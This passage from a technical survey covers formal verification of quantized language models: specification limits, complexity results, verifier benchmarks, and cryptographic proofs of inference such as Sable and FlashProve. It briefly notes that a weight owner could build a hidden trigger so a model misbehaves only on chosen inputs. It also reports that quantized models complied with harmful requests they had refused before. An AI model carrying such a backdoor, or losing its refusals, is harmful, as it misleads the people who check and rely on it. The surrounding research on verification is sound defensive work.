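*KIVI* (2024) introduced a common version of this, which quantizes keys in groups of tokens and keeps the most recent ones in full precision. In *FlagRot* (2026), a group has 32 tokens, and the program quantizes it once it is full. Attention therefore uses the 16-bit key of token 5 when the model computes token 20, but the quantized key by token 40. An ordinary pass uses a single value for each token's key, so it computes the wrong function.

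An encoding can easily handle this by including both versions and selecting the right one for each pair of tokens, since position alone determines which version attention uses. The scale is harder to handle because it depends on the largest and smallest of 32 keys, which creates the same kind of coupling as dynamic scales, but between tokens.

A scale that covers the whole cache is worse. *GPU-Accelerated INT8 Quantization for KV Cache Compression in Large Language Models* (2026) sets one scale per channel from the largest key among all the tokens. If the largest key so far is 1.0, the scale is 1/127, and a key of 0.4 gets the code 51, which represents 0.402. If a later token has a key of 4.0 and the program recomputes the scale, 0.4 gets the code 13, which represents 0.409. The quantized value of an earlier key can then change at every step, and the encoding may need as many versions of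 it as there are generated tokens.

Static scales avoid all of this. *KVQuant* (2024) calibrates the key scales in advance and reports that it can then quantize each channel accurately without groups. Solberg's function also uses static scales for keys and values, so one pass describes it exactly.

### Programs that process prompts and replies differently

Floating-point programs can break the one-pass form even when the cache is not quantized. They process a prompt many tokens at a time and a reply one token at a time, and may add numbers in a different order in each mode. Chen compared the two modes on Qwen3-1.7B using the same 8-bit kernel and found that the top token differed at 8.6% of positions. Restricting the weight scales to powers of two lowered this to 2.9%, but Chen could not find the cause of the remaining differences.

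Output can also vary when a server reuses the cache from an earlier request that began with the same text. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with tasks in which the model calls software tools over several turns. Reusing the cache instead of recomputing it changed 37.4% of the episodes with 16-bit weights and 82.5% with 4-bit weights. When the 4-bit weights ran through the 16-bit kernels, the rate was about the same as for the 16-bit model, so most of the increase came from the 4-bit kernels' arithmetic.

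When the experimenters restored the cache state, each path gave exactly the same results every time. The model was therefore a deterministic function of the prompt and the cache, so a verifier would have to encode both. An integer model such as Solberg's does not have this problem.

### What a formula can say about a reply

The prompts and the loop affect how hard a proof is. The specification problem concerns whether the claim that people care about can be written down at all. The argument runs as follows:

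1. A verifier can prove only what someone has written as a formula or program.
2. The outputs of a language model are logits and token numbers.
3. Whether a reply is harmless depends on what it means and what people do with it, and nobody can express that in terms of token numbers.
4. A verifier therefore cannot prove that replies are harmless. It can only prove some substitute.

Formulas about logits and token numbers can express many properties. The property "the model never chooses token k here" fails only if some prompt makes z_k at least as large as every other logit, so a solver can search for such a prompt using linear constraints on the logits. To check that two models agree on the next token, the solver needs both models in one formula and searches for a prompt where their top tokens differ. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), the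 standard file formats for verification problems could refer to only one network at a time, but researchers can get around this by merging the two networks.

Rules about patterns work too. Sälzer and colleagues give the example that a key from a set K must be followed immediately by a value from a set V. With one switch per token at each position t, the rule for a generated reply is

(sum of the switches for K at t) ≤ (sum of the switches for V at t + 1)

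Rules about words need more care than rules about tokens, because a model can build the same word from different tokens. An eight-letter word can be divided in up to 128 ways, and a rule that forbids one token still allows every division that doesn't use it. Such a rule also doesn't block misspellings or translations.

Harmlessness is much harder to express as a formula. Wadhwa and colleagues write that properties like this have no complete formal specification. They substitute an oracle, which can be any deterministic program that accepts or rejects a finished reply, and their guarantees hold only relative to it. Nazeri and colleagues allow the oracle to be a list of banned tokens, a trained classifier or a human moderator, since their method only needs the oracle's verdicts on particular replies. A solver needs the oracle encoded in its formula, so it cannot use a human moderator.

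The formula could include a classifier, since a classifier is also a neural network. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) proposes this for properties that people cannot write down, and suggests that regulators could supply the networks. This is the best available answer to the third premise, but it does not refute the conclusion, because a model proved to always satisfy the classifier could still give a harmful reply that the classifier wrongly accepts.

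Verification is also harder when a model generates programs, because the harm then depends on what the code does. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether an agent will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. The question becomes decidable when memory and running time are limited, but it remains intractable.

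Having a model translate ordinary language into formulas does not help much either. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that the formulas usually have correct syntax but often have the wrong meaning, so a proof based on them can give false assurance.

### Whether narrow properties are worth proving

Researchers disagree about how much the specification problem matters. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that model weights are intractable to reason about and that proofs treating floating-point numbers as real numbers are irrelevant. Bit-precise verification answers the objection about real numbers, but it makes the weights even harder to reason about.

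The talk also criticizes *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which proposes combining a verifier with a safety specification and a model of the world. Hatfield-Dodds objects that this still leaves the problem of showing that the world model is accurate. Under the proposal, the world model can be incomplete as long as it has enough detail for the specification. That is reasonable for a robot arm, but much less so for a general chatbot, whose replies can affect almost anything. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson similarly argues that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules from which to derive strong guarantees.

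Steve Omohundro, who advocates provably safe systems, replied in the discussion of Dickson's post that engineers can design systems so that specific claims are provable, such as that a device never leaks its cryptographic keys, and do not have to verify arbitrary systems. A critic in the same discussion accepted claims of this kind, such as that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, but asked how anyone could specify that a program never triggers an unknown bug in a remote server.

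The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because both accept narrow properties, which conventional software engineering also depends on. *Deep Learning & Software Engineering* (2020) recommends partial specifications for neural networks, which state conditions that are necessary for correctness but may not be sufficient. The critics are right that no collection of such conditions fully defines "harmless".

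For quantized models, agreement with the original is probably the most useful narrow property, because it needs no definition of harm. Developers test the original extensively, and a proof of agreement would extend those results to the quantized model. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) suggests how many tokens such a proof would have to cover. With 4-bit quantization, Qwen2.5-7B complied with 465 harmful requests that it had previously refused. Every one of those replies differed from the original refusal at the first token, so agreement on that token alone would have ruled them all out. Mistral-7B complied with 50 such requests, but only about 8% of those replies differed at the first token, and some matched the original refusal for as many as 30 tokens.

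## Model size and worst-case complexity

To prove that two models agree on even a single token, a solver has to account for every layer of both. Two arguments suggest that this is hopeless. Researchers have proved that verification is hard in the worst case, and a language model needs far more constraints than any solver has handled exactly. These arguments are separate, though people often conflate them. Solvers handle many problems that are hard in the worst case, and even a theoretically easy problem can be too large for any computer to solve.

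### Does quantization make verification harder?

Complexity theorists classify problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length of their description. A problem is in NP if a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of that length. PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and most researchers believe that some of these are harder than any problem in NP. In NEXPTIME, solutions can be exponentially long and take exponentially long to check. A problem is hard for a class if an efficient method for solving it would give an efficient method for every problem in the class, and complete if it is also in the class.

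Verification is a search for a counterexample. Anyone who has one can check it by running the network on it and seeing the property fail, so the search is in NP as long as the counterexample is short. But nobody knows a general way to write short proofs that no counterexample exists.

The search is also NP-hard, because a network can evaluate logical formulas. For inputs of 0 and 1, the clause "a or not b or c" has the value

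min(1, a + (1 − b) + c)

and n clauses all hold exactly when

max(0, (sum of the clause values) − (n − 1))

equals 1. Finding an input that produces a 1 is therefore the same as satisfying the formula, which is a standard NP-complete problem called 3-SAT. Alsmann and colleagues point out that the weights in this construction are so simple that almost any quantized arithmetic can represent them, provided it can count up to n. Low precision therefore doesn't make verification easy.

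Henzinger and colleagues argued that quantization makes neural networks harder to verify. They proved that verifying a quantized feed-forward network is PSPACE-hard if the property can use bitwise operations on the outputs, whereas verifying a real-valued network against linear properties is NP-complete. They saw this as part of the reason verifiers for quantized networks lagged behind those for real-valued ones.

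The proof relies on neurons with extremely large bit widths. It translates statements such as "for every a there is a b that differs from a" into networks. One neuron always outputs the two-bit number 01, whose bits are the two possible values of a. Another outputs a two-bit number that depends on the input, and its bits give a choice of b for each value of a. The property requires the two numbers to differ in every bit. The output 10 satisfies it, so the statement is true.

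With k universally quantified variables, each neuron needs 2ᵏ bits. Thirty such variables require neurons more than a billion bits wide, but that width can be written in 31 binary digits, so a short problem description can have an enormous solution. A 32-bit accumulator has room for only five such variables.

Alsmann and colleagues corrected the earlier account in 2026. When the weights are given in the arithmetic the network runs in, a counterexample is never much longer than the network's description, and verification is NP-complete for both linear and bitwise properties. Their theorems show that verification becomes PSPACE-hard only when the width is a separate input written in binary and the property is bitwise, although their introduction attributes the extra hardness to the richer properties. An 8-bit model on existing hardware has a fixed width, so the PSPACE result does not apply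 to it.

Alsmann and colleagues conclude that sound tools for quantized networks are feasible with no asymptotic overhead compared with real-valued ones. This would be too optimistic as a claim about practical speed. Once a solver has settled which neurons are active in a real-valued network with max(0, x), it is left with a linear program, which it can solve in polynomial time. In a quantized network, it must still handle all the rounding. An 8-bit neuron with clipping has 256 flat steps, while its real-valued counterpart has two straight pieces. Both problems are NP-complete despite this difference.

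### Transformers and the length of the prompt

Sälzer and colleagues studied whether a program can decide if a transformer encoder accepts at least one text. With no limit on text length or numerical precision, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no program gives the right answer for every encoder.

The proof uses tiling puzzles. A puzzle has a set of tiles, rules about which tiles may be neighbors, and a triangular board with rows of one tile, two tiles, three tiles and so on. A text can list the tiles row by row. Attention can then compare each tile with the next one in its row and the one below it, because the encoder can calculate both positions. The encoder accepts exactly the texts that solve the puzzle. No program can decide in general whether a puzzle has a solution of some size, so no program can decide in general whether an encoder accepts at least one text. The result holds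 even if the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the text's length.

Fixed-width arithmetic makes it decidable whether a transformer encoder accepts at least one text. The encoder can then represent only finitely many positions, so its information about position has to repeat or stop changing. Sälzer and colleagues show that any sufficiently long text therefore contains a stretch that can be deleted without changing the output. It follows that if the encoder accepts any text, it accepts one of at most exponential length. That text can still be exponentially long, and they prove that the problem is NEXPTIME-hard when positions can be encoded arbitrarily. They call exact verification of such encoders practically intractable.

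Limiting the text length changes the complexity result again, and the change depends on whether the limit is written in binary or unary. A limit of 16,384 tokens takes only 15 digits to write in binary, so the text can be exponentially longer than the written limit. In unary, the same limit takes 16,384 marks, so the text is at most as long as the written limit.

| Network | Setting | Complexity |
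|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | Exact fractions, linear property | NP-complete |
| Feed-forward | Fixed width, linear or bitwise property | NP-complete |
| Feed-forward | Width as a separate input, linear property | NP-complete |
| Feed-forward | Width as a separate input, bitwise property, fixed-point numbers | PSPACE-complete |
| Transformer encoder | No limit on length or precision | undecidable |
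| Transformer encoder | Fixed width, any length | decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |
| Transformer encoder | Limited length, limit in binary | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Transformer encoder | Limited length, limit in unary | NP-complete |

The last row best matches a deployed model with a fixed context window. The hardware has to process every position in the window, and a solver's formula needs constraints for each of them, so a window of 16,384 tokens is a problem of size 16,384, not 15, the number of bits needed to write 16,384. A deployed model can't accept the texts of unlimited length that the undecidability result depends on, or the texts exponentially longer than the problem's description that the NEXPTIME results depend on.

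The hardness results may not apply directly to language models, because the proofs use hardmax, which gives all the weight to the highest score, and Sälzer and colleagues leave open whether the results also hold for softmax. Their encoder also attends to later tokens, which a language model cannot do, although it could probably make the same comparisons by attending only to earlier ones. Membership in NP is more certain, because it only requires running the model on a proposed counterexample and checking the reply.

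These theorems describe how the computation needed for verification grows over an infinite family of models, so they don't set a lower limit for any particular model. Verifying Qwen2.5-32B with a fixed context window is a single finite problem, and its difficulty depends on its size and structure.

### Counting the operations

For each token, each layer of Qwen2.5-32B multiplies about 488 million weights by activations, 425 million in the feed-forward block and 63 million in attention. The model's 64 layers together compute about 31 billion products per token.

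Attention adds products of two activations. A prompt of 1,024 tokens contains 524,800 pairs of a token with itself or an earlier token. For each pair, a head of dimension 128 needs 128 products for the score and another 128 for the weighted sum of the values. With 40 heads and 64 layers, the total is

524,800 × 256 × 40 × 64 ≈ 3.4 × 10¹¹

The table gives the main counts for a short and a longer prompt, leaving out the output layer.

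| Operation | 10 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Weight times activation | 3.1 × 10¹¹ | 3.2 × 10¹³ |
| Rounding after a matrix product | 4.7 × 10⁷ | 4.8 × 10⁹ |
| Activation times activation, in attention | 3.6 × 10⁷ | 3.4 × 10¹¹ |
| Exponential in softmax | 1.4 × 10⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁹ |
| SiLU | 1.8 × 10⁷ | 1.8 × 10⁹ |

The largest row, which counts products with constant weights, is not the hardest for a solver, because an integer linear program can put thousands of these products in a single constraint. Each rounding, however, needs its own constraints, and at 1,024 tokens there are about 45 million times as many roundings as neurons in the small MNIST classifier.

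The products in attention are about 1% of all products at this length, but they take up most of the encoding. Each one adds eight new variables and 32 inequalities, for a total of about 2.8 × 10¹² variables and 1.1 × 10¹³ inequalities. Storing one four-byte number per inequality would take 44 terabytes. A bit-vector solver would need at least 64 AND gates per product, or more than 2 × 10¹³ in total.

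Shortening the prompt to ten tokens reduces the number of attention products by a factor of almost 10,000, but the number of roundings by a factor of only about 100. The solver would still have to handle 47 million roundings and more than a billion inequalities for attention.

Solberg provides a measured figure for comparison. One run of his integer version of Qwen2.5-32B on 16,384 tokens produces a trace, or record of the computation, with about 6 × 10¹¹ values and 7 × 10¹¹ table lookups. The run involves about 5 × 10¹⁴ products with weights, so the trace clearly doesn't list each product separately. At this length, softmax needs about 3.4 × 10¹¹ exponentials, which would account for roughly half the lookups if each exponential takes one. (It is a coincidence that this equals the number of attention products at 1,024 tokens.)

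### Checking one run and searching all runs

Solberg's system proves that a trace of this size is correct in 398 seconds on one GPU, so the number of operations alone does not make a computation infeasible to check. But the prover has every value in the trace. To check a softmax division, for example, it only has to confirm an inequality between three known integers: the weighted sum, the divisor and the rounded result. Each entry follows from earlier entries by a fixed rule, so a checker can go through the trace once, with work roughly proportional to its length.

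Solberg's timings fit this. Proving took 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens and 398 seconds for 16,384, or 4.3 times as long for four times as many tokens. Four separate sequences of 4,096 tokens took only 253 seconds, because tokens in different sequences do not attend to each other.

A solver is given the same inequality with all three integers unknown and must rule out every combination of values that would break the property. In 3-SAT, for example, a program can check one assignment of 100 variables against 500 clauses by looking at each clause once. If it has to search the same formula by trying every assignment, it may have to check as many as 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, assignments.

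Good solvers avoid most of this work by proving that whole groups of inputs are safe. A branch-and-bound verifier first computes bounds for the full set of inputs. If these don't prove the property, it splits the problem in two, for example by assuming that a neuron is active in one half and inactive in the other, and computes tighter bounds for each half. It drops a branch as soon as the bounds prove the property there. If the first bounds are tight enough, the verifier doesn't need to split at all, but if it must check every combination of 40 such choices, it has 2⁴⁰ ≈ 10¹² subproblems to solve.

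Search time therefore depends more on how loose the bounds are than on how large the network is. CROWN computes linear bounds by tracing each intermediate number back through all the earlier layers. In Qwen2.5-32B, a ten-token prompt has 47 million rounded numbers. Tracing one of them back takes on the order of 10¹¹ multiplications, so a full round of bounds would take roughly 10¹⁹, or about a day on a GPU that performs 10¹⁴ per second. A 1,024-token prompt would take about 10,000 times as many, which a large cluster could perform. Size alone would not prevent a developer from computing one round of bounds for a short prompt, but after 64 layers the bounds would almost certainly be too loose to prove anything, and each split would require repeating much of the work.

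### How far current verifiers have scaled

NP-hardness does not imply that verification is impossible. Integer linear programming is NP-complete, yet companies routinely solve large instances of it. Worst-case theorems guarantee only that some networks are hard to verify, and those networks may look nothing like trained ones.

VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, includes a benchmark that turns random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables into networks, much as the hardness proof does. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that four tools solved all 100 instances, half of which were unsatisfiable. This shows that the tools can handle the kind of structure that makes the problem NP-hard, but not that they can handle hard formulas in general, because these formulas are small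 by the standards of modern SAT solvers.

Worst cases matter more if the person who built the model is not trustworthy. Someone who controls the weights could build a hard formula into them, so that the model misbehaves only on inputs that satisfy it. No verifier can be efficient on every such model unless P = NP.

α,β-CROWN won in 2026. It combines linear bounds with branch and bound and processes many subproblems at once on a GPU. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a new step in α,β-CROWN that more than halved the problem size and running time on one task, verifying the stability of neural controllers. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding agent, came second in 2026, solving 3,108 instances to the winner's 3,164.

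The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on six of the benchmarks. An instance counts as solved if the tool proves the property or finds a counterexample.

| Networks | Parameters | Numbers in the input | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16, a photograph classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 of 18 |
| Image generators, some with transformers | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Binarized traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 36 of 45 |
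| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Networks built from 3-SAT formulas | 100–35,000 | 2–100 | 100 of 100 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The tool solved every instance on VGGNet16, which has 138 million parameters, but only 61.5% on vision transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Part of this gap comes from the choice of instances. The transformer benchmark leaves out images that a basic version of CROWN can verify easily and allows 100 seconds for each of the rest. The VGGNet16 instances had 20 minutes on average, and some of them change only a single pixel. Still, these transformers have just two or three layers, and their designers replaced layer normalization with a simpler operation to make verification easier.

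Another tool, ACT, reported proving all 200 transformer instances. This is weak evidence because the benchmark excludes nearly all cases with known counterexamples, so it would rarely expose a false proof. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks.

Verification can be difficult even for networks trained to make it easy. In tests by the developer of another benchmark, α,β-CROWN timed out on 5% of 60,000 robustness problems for six such image classifiers, with a 1,000-second limit per problem. Widening one classifier raised its share of timeouts from 6.6% to 14.3%. When the allowed change to the images was four times as large, widening did not affect the share of timeouts, which was only 1.3%.

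Qwen2.5-32B has about 235 times as many parameters as VGGNet16 and more than 400,000 times as many as the vision transformers, which are closer to it in structure. At 8 bits per weight, it would not fit in the 24 GB of memory on the GPU that the winning tool used. The sentence classifiers are the only language benchmark, and each is a tiny network that takes as input 30 numbers summarizing a sentence. A separate language model produces those numbers, and the proofs do not cover that model. Work on larger models has begun. Ladner and colleagues cite *ZonoGPT* (2026), in which the developers of NeuralSAT, another competing tool, work towards bounds for large GPT models.

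Most of these results are also not bit-precise, because many of the algorithms assume real arithmetic, as Ladner and colleagues note. The traffic-sign classifiers come closest to the quantized case, because nearly all their weights are either +1 or −1. α,β-CROWN solved 36 instances there, all by finding counterexamples, and no tool in the competition proved any property of these networks. Many of the properties may be false, since some of them let every pixel change by up to 15 grey levels, but nine of the 45 remained undecided.

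## Proofs that one output was computed correctly

Solvers that search over all inputs cannot handle large language models, but one kind of bit-exact guarantee exists for a single run. A server can prove that a stated reply is exactly what a particular integer model computes from a stated prompt, and a customer can check the proof without having the weights.

Sable, Solberg's proof system, is the most precisely documented example. The statement it proves contains the prompt, the reply, the rule for choosing tokens, a random number from the customer that seeds any sampling, and a commitment to the weights (a short hash that fixes them). It also contains the rule for stopping, since a server could otherwise cut a reply short and prove only that the fragment was computed correctly. The customer must know every token the model read, because if the server secretly adds a system prompt, its proof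 is about a different prompt and the check fails.

### From a run to constraints

The server runs the model and records every intermediate value. Each step then becomes a constraint on these values. In the example neuron from QVIP, the weighted sum was 50, and dividing by 16 and rounding gave 3. The server supplies both numbers, A = 50 and y = 3, and has to show that

A + 8 − 16y

is one of the integers from 0 to 15. Here it is 10, so the rounding is correct. For a curve such as SiLU, the server shows that the input and output appear together in a fixed table.

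Unlike a solver, the server knows every value, so the only difficulty is the number of constraints. A proof for 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B involves about 10¹¹ table lookups, too many for a customer to check one by one. Proof systems therefore use random numbers to combine the constraints in a finite field, here the integers modulo a prime p. Sable uses p = 2,130,706,433, just below 2³¹, because such small numbers make the prover fast.

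### Checking a sum at a random point

Matrix products are long sums, and a method called sumcheck verifies them. The neuron's sum was 9·10 − 20·2 = 50. Its inputs, 10 and 2, lie on the line a(X) = 10 − 8X at X = 0 and X = 1, and its weights, 9 and −20, lie on w(X) = 9 − 29X. The product of the two lines is

g(X) = 90 − 362X + 232X²

and g(0) + g(1) = 90 − 40 = 50.

The server sends the coefficients of g. The customer checks that g(0) + g(1) is 50, picks a random point such as X = 5, and computes g(5) = 4,080. This must equal a(5) · w(5) = (−30) · (−136), and it does. A server that claimed a sum of 60 would have to send a different quadratic, and two different quadratics agree at no more than two points. Sable picks the random point from an extension field with about 2¹²⁴ elements, so a false claim almost never passes the check.

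Each round halves the number of terms in the sum, so a dot product with 5,120 terms takes 13 rounds. Random coefficients can also combine all the dot products in a matrix multiplication into one sum, so the customer's work grows much more slowly than the server's.

The customer still needs a(5) and w(5). The value for the activations becomes a new claim about the previous step, so the proof works backwards from the reply to the prompt. The value for the weights must match the commitment. Before hashing the weights, the server encodes them with an error-correcting code, so that changing even one weight changes a large share of the symbols. Checking 153 random places is therefore enough to catch a server that uses different weights.

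The two sides do not need to exchange messages, because the server derives the random numbers from a hash of everything it has sent so far. Solberg calculates that each attempt at cheating succeeds with probability about 2⁻¹⁰³. The calculation treats the hash as a random function, and one step combines published theorems in a way that no single published theorem covers.

### Lookups

Suppose a server has to show that 10, 3 and 10 all appear in a table of the integers from 0 to 15. It commits to a count for each table entry, and the customer checks at a random Z that

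1/(Z − 10) + 1/(Z − 3) + 1/(Z − 10) = 2/(Z − 10) + 1/(Z − 3)

The left side has one term per lookup, and the right side has one term per table entry, multiplied by that entry's count. A lookup of 20 would add 1/(Z − 20) to the left side, and no term on the right side could match it.

The server could still cheat by looking up 20 exactly p times, because the extra terms would add up to p/(Z − 20), which is zero modulo p. A proof for 16,384 tokens has 7.2 × 10¹¹ lookups, more than 300 times p, so this attack is possible in principle. Sable prevents it by dividing the lookups into 726 groups, each with fewer than p lookups and its own counts.

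### Why the constraints must not wrap

The same problem affects ordinary constraints. The model computes with integers, but the proof checks equations modulo p, where a number that passes p starts again from zero. With p = 97, the server could claim that the neuron's output is 9. Then

50 + 8 − 16·9 = −86

which equals 11 modulo 97. Since 11 is between 0 and 15, the false output passes. A second check, that y lies between 0 and 8, rules this out, because 3 is the only value in that range that passes the first check.

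Sable adds bounds like this to every constraint, so that an equation can hold modulo p only if it holds for ordinary integers. Solberg proves this for all inputs. The bounds are easy to get wrong. In normalization, 130,050 × 2¹⁴ is p + 32,767, so without one of the bounds, a server could treat a row whose squares sum to 130,050 as if they summed to about 2. Solberg added another bound during development, after a random search found incorrect accumulator values that passed without it.

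### Integer and floating-point proofs

A proof system can also represent floating-point arithmetic, but this takes far more computation. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (Yoon, Zhang and Liao, September 2026) compared the two kinds of arithmetic for one token passing through the seven weight matrices in one block of Qwen2.5-14B.

| | Integer (measured) | Floating point (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| One block | 95.46 seconds | 33.87 hours |
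| All 48 blocks | about 76 minutes | about 67 days |

Only the integer time for one block is a full measurement. The floating-point time for one block is scaled up from the time to prove eight output columns of each matrix. The 48-block figures come from multiplying the one-block figures. The integer and floating-point times also come from different proof systems, so the ratio of nearly 1,300 between them partly reflects differences in software. A large gap is still to be expected, because a floating-point sum needs constraints for exponents and rounding at every addition.

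Using fewer bits doesn't necessarily make an integer proof faster to produce. Yoon and colleagues found that the proving time for GPT-2 models hardly changed between 8 and 16 bits. Proving time jumps when values no longer fit in the field, because each one then needs several field elements. Larger tables can also slow proving. For GPT-2 Small, increasing two kinds of table from 2¹⁶ to 2²⁴ entries raised the time from 103 to 266 seconds.

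### What a proof costs

Solberg measured Sable on one GPU with 96 GB of memory, and timed the checking on a single CPU core.

| Model | Tokens | Proving | Proof size | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 | 92.5 s | 135 MiB | 19 s |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 | 398 s | 346 MiB | 40 s |
| Qwen3-32B | 4,096 | 122 s | 165 MiB | 27 s |
| Qwen3-32B | 16,384 | 669 s | 477 MiB | 56 s |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4,096 | 85 s | 106 MiB | 20 s |
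| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 16,384 | 266 s | 220 MiB | 30 s |

For Qwen2.5-32B, proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the same integer model and about 90 times as long as running an 8-bit floating-point version in a standard serving program. At public GPU prices, the 92.5-second proof costs 6.4 cents. A sequence of 32,000 tokens does not fit in the GPU's memory.

Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, meaning they reveal some of the data they are about. Each proof exposes the encoded weights at new random places, and anyone who collected about 19,000 proofs could solve for every weight. Sable is therefore suitable only for models whose weights are already public.

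This limits its usefulness, because anyone with public weights and a suitable GPU can rerun the model. Solberg's software runs the computation covered by the 4,096-token proof in 1.86 seconds, a tenth of the time it takes to check the proof, and an honest rerun gives the same bits. For now, the proof mainly helps people without a suitable GPU. Solberg plans a further layer that would shrink the proofs and hide the weights, but has built only parts of it.

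### What the integer model loses

The proof applies to the integer model, so its usefulness is limited by that model's quality. The table compares the integer versions with the 16-bit originals. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Same greedy token | Increase in perplexity | MMLU, integer / 16-bit | GSM8K, integer / 16-bit |
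|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86.3% | 8.3% | 81.8% / 83.2% | 88.0% / 88.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.4% | 6.6% | 80.4% / 81.8% | 92.2% / 93.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 88.7% | 1.9% | 78.0% / 79.6% | 91.4% / 92.7% |

The losses on the two tests are small, but ordinary 8-bit versions lose less. For Qwen2.5-32B, the ordinary versions raise perplexity by 0.7% (floating point) and 1.6% (integers). A model's behavior can also change in ways that test scores don't show. The integer version of Qwen3-32B began 40% of its GSM8K answers in a rambling, step-by-step style, compared with 7% for the original, and answers in that style were wrong more often.

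More precision would narrow the perplexity gap but make proving slower. Solberg estimates that 12-bit queries and keys, which would remove 37% of the gap for Qwen2.5-32B, would increase proving time by 30% at 4,096 tokens and 68% at 16,384.

An 8.3% increase in perplexity is fairly good for a proof-friendly model. Yoon and colleagues used static scales, and most of their models had more than ten times their original perplexity with 8-bit activations. Their tables also caused problems. In one normalization step of Qwen2.5-7B, the inputs ranged from 0 to about 65,461, and a table with 65,536 evenly spaced entries treated 66% of them as zero. A table with 2²⁴ entries fixed this. Solberg's integer model can use a small table because it first factors out a power of two.

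### zkLLM and FlashProve

Proofs for language models became practical only recently. zkLLM, from 2024, took 803 seconds to produce a proof for 2,048 tokens of a 13-billion-parameter Llama model. Per parameter and token, Sable is 40 to 64 times faster on Qwen2.5-32B, although Solberg notes that part of the speedup comes from a better GPU. The two systems also prove different things. zkLLM hides the weights but approximates the non-linear functions without specifying exactly which integer model the server should run.

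Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve to address the problem that users cannot tell whether a reply came from the advertised model, a cheaper one substituted by a routing service, or an attacker who altered the text. Anthropic also suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times.

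Solberg compares FlashProve with Sable in detail. FlashProve works on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 16 billion of its 400.7 billion parameters for each token. FlashProve also replaces the model with an integer function, and it processes a batch of 24 prompts of 1,024 tokens in 223 seconds on one H100 GPU. Each proof is about 19 MB and hides the weights. Its developers proved the security of the protocol in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but they only tested the software that implements it.

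By default, each FlashProve proof covers only the next token under greedy decoding. An optional setting covers every token of a reply, but with a looser test than greedy choice. FlashProve doesn't check sampling or detect when a server cuts a reply short. Sable covers the whole reply, including sampling and stopping, and therefore proves a stronger statement, although FlashProve is ahead on model size and privacy.

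### The dispute over integer substitutes

Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that these systems prove the outputs of integer models that nobody serves. Providers run floating-point models, which sometimes choose different tokens. FlashProve's integer model disagrees with the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. An honest provider may therefore be unable to prove a reply that it generated. Song adds that a failure to produce a proof can leak information, because whether the proof fails depends on activations that it should hide.

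FlashProve-Next leaves the provider's software almost unchanged. As the model runs, the system records and commits to the inputs and outputs of its operations. It then recomputes random blocks of the computation from their recorded inputs and checks that each recorded output is within an allowed rounding error of the recomputed one. Because each check starts from recorded values, errors do not build up across layers. In tests on five models, it did not wrongly reject any of 1.85 million blocks of matrix products or 1.96 million rows from other operations.

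However, the guarantee is no longer exact. With the default settings, a provider can skip almost half of the computation or replace almost half of the tokens and still pass. If at least half of the computation is bad, the probability that 105 random samples all miss it is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵. A cheater who makes 2⁶⁴ attempts has at most a 2⁻⁴¹ chance of passing even once. Lowering the threshold from a half to a tenth requires 691 samples instead of 105, which makes proving take about 6.6 times as much work.

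The allowed error also lets a provider cheat. Song found that on texts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, a provider could skip 34–55% of the computation and stay within the allowed range by ignoring tokens with very low attention weights. Stricter checks reduced this to 19–37%. Song lists this attack as outside the guarantee, along with more exotic ones that could skip even more.

FlashProve-Next is also less mature. Its main full result is a proof for Qwen3-0.6B that took 450 seconds of GPU time, and the argument that this version hides all private data is still incomplete. However, the proof is only 8 MiB and takes about 10 milliseconds to check. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) also replace full proofs with sampling, because full proofs can take hundreds of seconds per query.

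Solberg addresses the substitution problem by serving the integer model itself, so the proof is about the model that customers use. This seems feasible. For one request at a time, his software generates 27.5 tokens per second, compared with 25.3 for an 8-bit floating-point version. With 32 requests at once, it runs at 79% of the floating-point speed and takes 2.7 times as long to process the prompts. Song's objection therefore applies to providers who keep serving a floating-point model, while those who switch have to decide whether the loss in accuracy and speed is acceptable.

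Song's approach is probably enough to catch a provider that routes requests to a much cheaper model. But it cannot replace a bit-exact proof, because it cannot show that any particular token is correct.

### One run at a time

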